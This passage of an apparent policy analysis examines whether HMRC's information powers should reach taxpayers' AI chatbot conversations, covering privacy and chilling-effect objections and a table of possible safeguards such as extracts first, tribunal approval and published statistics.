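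The government's impact assessment barely addresses privacy. Shepheard (2026), in *HMRC wants your crypto records from us. We do not have them*, quotes the July version, which identified no impacts beyond the small burden on businesses. Ben Shepheard is a co-founder of Recap, the tax software company that objected to the developers' duty to help. HMRC has since revised its count of businesses, but a better count would still leave out the main impact of reading chats, which is on the privacy of the people who wrote them.

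Exporting a customer's log might take a business only ten minutes, but the customer loses control of a year of private messages. A court applying the fourth question in Bank Mellat would have to weigh that loss too. It would also consider how much the power helps HMRC collect tax, which depends on how often officers need information from chats that they cannot get from invoices or ordinary questions.

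### Four objections to reading chats

Anne Strickland of the TaxPayers' Alliance, which campaigns for lower taxes, called demands for chats "a deeply intrusive overreach". That fairly describes a demand for someone's full chat history, but not a request for the calculation behind a disputed gain. The case against the power has four main premises, which do not all support the same conclusion.

People tell chatbots about private matters such as a divorce, often in the same conversation as a tax question. HMRC could answer any claim that chats should be off limits by pointing out that emails, diaries and bank statements can be just as revealing, and that tribunals have dealt with all of them. But chatbots encourage people to explain themselves at length and keep the result in one place, which is a reason to object to HMRC taking whole conversations, though not extracts.

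A taxpayer who reads that HMRC may inspect "anything" can hardly be surprised that this includes her chats, which weakens the objection that the word gives people little notice. The current law is also very broad. Tax Journal's *FA 2008 Sch 36 information powers* points out that virtually every business keeps its records on computer, so section 114 gives HMRC access to all those computers. MPs knew they were dealing with computer records when they created the powers, since Curtis (2008), in *Powers and safeguards*, lists computer records and safeguards among the subjects of their committee debate.

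The objection is stronger when it concerns what officials may do with the power. In R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police (2020), the Court of Appeal held that police use of facial recognition cameras in public places was a proportionate interference with private life but still unlawful, because the police's policies left individual officers too much choice about whom to look for and where to put the cameras. Section 114 is similarly vague about how much of an account a specialist may read, although it does require a connection with tax information.

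HMRC can change its guidance without asking Parliament, and it relies heavily on guidance in these reforms. In its note on the clause on identifying taxpayers, HMRC says that the new term is "not normally intended to capture sensitive personal data" and that guidance will reflect this. It makes no similar promise in its note on section 114, although a specialist is much more likely to come across such data there.

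HMRC's best reply is that guidance has some legal force. Public bodies normally have to follow their published policies unless they have a good reason not to, and courts consider those policies when deciding whether a power is clear enough. Guidance is also easier to update than legislation when technology changes. But HMRC could withdraw a promise to read only relevant messages as easily as it made it. The objection therefore still applies to section 114. It is weaker for information notices, because the "reasonably required" test is in the Act.

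Ministers recently rejected a similar limit on another HMRC power. According to Tax Adviser's *Finance Bill* (2026), the Liberal Democrat MP Joshua Reynolds proposed a clause, suggested by the Chartered Institute of Taxation, requiring HMRC to discipline tax advisers in a "reasonable and proportionate" way. Dan Tomlinson, the minister, replied that HMRC would not use the powers for minor breaches, and saw no need to add anything to the legislation. MPs who ask for a limit on reading chats can expect much the same answer.

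The government must consult the data protection regulator, long known as the Information Commissioner's Office, when it prepares legislation about processing personal data. Before they vote on the clause, MPs could ask what the regulator was told about chats and what it advised.

**Fear of disclosure may stop people asking honest questions.** Some of the best evidence of such an effect comes from 2013, when newspapers published Edward Snowden's leaks about mass surveillance by American intelligence agencies. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016) studied 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects linked to terrorism. Their readership had been rising before the leaks, but dropped straight afterwards and kept falling. The economists Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker examined Google searches in 41 countries and found that people became less likely to use terms they thought might get them into trouble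 with the American government.

Tax questions are different. The leaks concerned secret surveillance of millions of people, while a taxpayer notice goes to one person whose tax HMRC is already checking. Few people would think a question about a kitchen is as risky as one about explosives. But someone typing a question in January can't know whether HMRC will open an enquiry in November. The planned duty to correct errors would give her another reason not to ask, because her chat could show exactly when she learned of a mistake.

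HMRC would also lose out if people stopped asking chatbots about tax. A landlord who is afraid to ask whether her kitchen counts as an improvement may simply deduct the cost, when a chatbot might have told her not to. People respond to what they believe HMRC can do, so an alarming headline could deter them even if the law is narrow. HMRC could easily reduce that risk by stating plainly when it would and would not ask for a chat.

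Software companies are already using the fear to sell their products. Two days after the Independent's report, *Your tax affairs are safe with us, says new AI company* (2026) advertised a private chatbot from the American company Strongwall.ai and called the HMRC changes "insane". Shepheard predicted that users of crypto tax software would move to foreign products that HMRC could reach only slowly. That worry is reasonable for a British software company but much less relevant to general chatbots, most of which already come from foreign companies.

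None of this shows that people in the UK are asking chatbots fewer tax questions. The Administrative Burdens Advisory Board could find out more by repeating its survey question about chatbots in 2027 and asking people who avoid them why. Without the second question, a general rise in AI use could easily hide a deterrent effect. For now, the objection is plausible enough to justify modest safeguards, but it could not justify putting every chat out of HMRC's reach.

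### Possible safeguards

Parliament could restrict access to chats in several ways, which differ a good deal in what they would cost HMRC.

| Safeguard | Main benefit to taxpayers | Cost to HMRC |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude chats from the powers | Complete privacy | Very high, because it would lose accounts and calculations that exist only in chats |
| Name chats in the definition | Clearer notice of what the law covers | Low, apart from updating the wording |
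| Ask for extracts first | Unrelated messages stay private | An extra step, and a risk that the taxpayer leaves something out |
| Tribunal approval for whole conversations | An independent check before anyone reads them | Staff time and delay in a minority of cases |
| Published statistics | Parliament can see how HMRC uses the power | Low |

Excluding chats from the powers would go too far, for the same reason that a privilege covering every AI conversation would. HMRC would also have to argue about whether each new product was a chatbot or bookkeeping software.

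Naming chats in the law would be more sensible, but it would not protect anyone by itself. The government's plans for regular data reporting by third parties offer a model for a more precise law. Under *Better use of new and improved third party data*, regulations will specify which data holders must report and what they must provide. That works when HMRC knows in advance what it wants from every bank. It would work less well in an individual check, where the useful record might be a chat, a voice note or a format that doesn't exist yet.

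Requiring officers to ask for extracts first would do the most good for the least cost. The officer would describe the subject and period, and the taxpayer would send the matching passages with a note of what she had left out. Officers would need an exception where they reasonably suspected that she would delete or alter the record. If HMRC doubted her selection, an official outside the case team could compare it with the full conversation and pass on only what was relevant. HMRC would have to pay for that official's time, but it already offers something similar in disputes over privilege.

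The tribunal could decide cases where extracts are not enough. The clause on late notices about people who have died, in *s114 and Sch 36 FA 2008 information powers Draft Legislation*, could be a starting point. An authorised officer would have to agree to the application, and a judge would have to find it justified. Unlike that clause, a rule for chats should normally let the taxpayer explain what else is in her conversation.

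Requiring approval would hinder HMRC more if it also applied to section 114 inspections, because a specialist may not know which parts of a system matter until he has looked. Parliament could let him inspect the software and its logs without approval, and require it only before he opens unrelated conversations. HMRC could then freely check the rule that produced a bookkeeping figure.

When HMRC sends a notice to an AI company, the taxpayer should also see what the company hands over. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's *Finance Bill briefing clause 252 and schedule 22 data gathering* welcomed a similar provision for giving people a copy of the data that others supply to HMRC about them. A copy would let the landlord point out that a log came from someone else's account or included her solicitor's advice. Providing it would cost little, although the tribunal would need to be able to delay it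 in a fraud investigation.

Security is another reason to limit what HMRC collects and how long it keeps it. Shepheard cites the case of a French tax administration employee who is alleged to have sold criminals the names, addresses and holdings of people who owned cryptoassets. He says he is not criticising HMRC's own security. A long chat history could be similarly useful to a blackmailer, so collecting fewer messages would limit the harm a leak could do.

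HMRC could help show whether any of these limits worked by publishing each year how many notices covered chats, how many went to AI companies, and how often the tribunal refused or narrowed a request. Officers would have to record this in each case, which is a small burden. Parliament required an annual report when it let HMRC approve its own notices to banks, and *Amending HMRC's civil information powers* describes the report as one of the safeguards. The July draft would abolish the duty to report. HMRC says it will keep publishing the figures, but it could later stop without asking Parliament.
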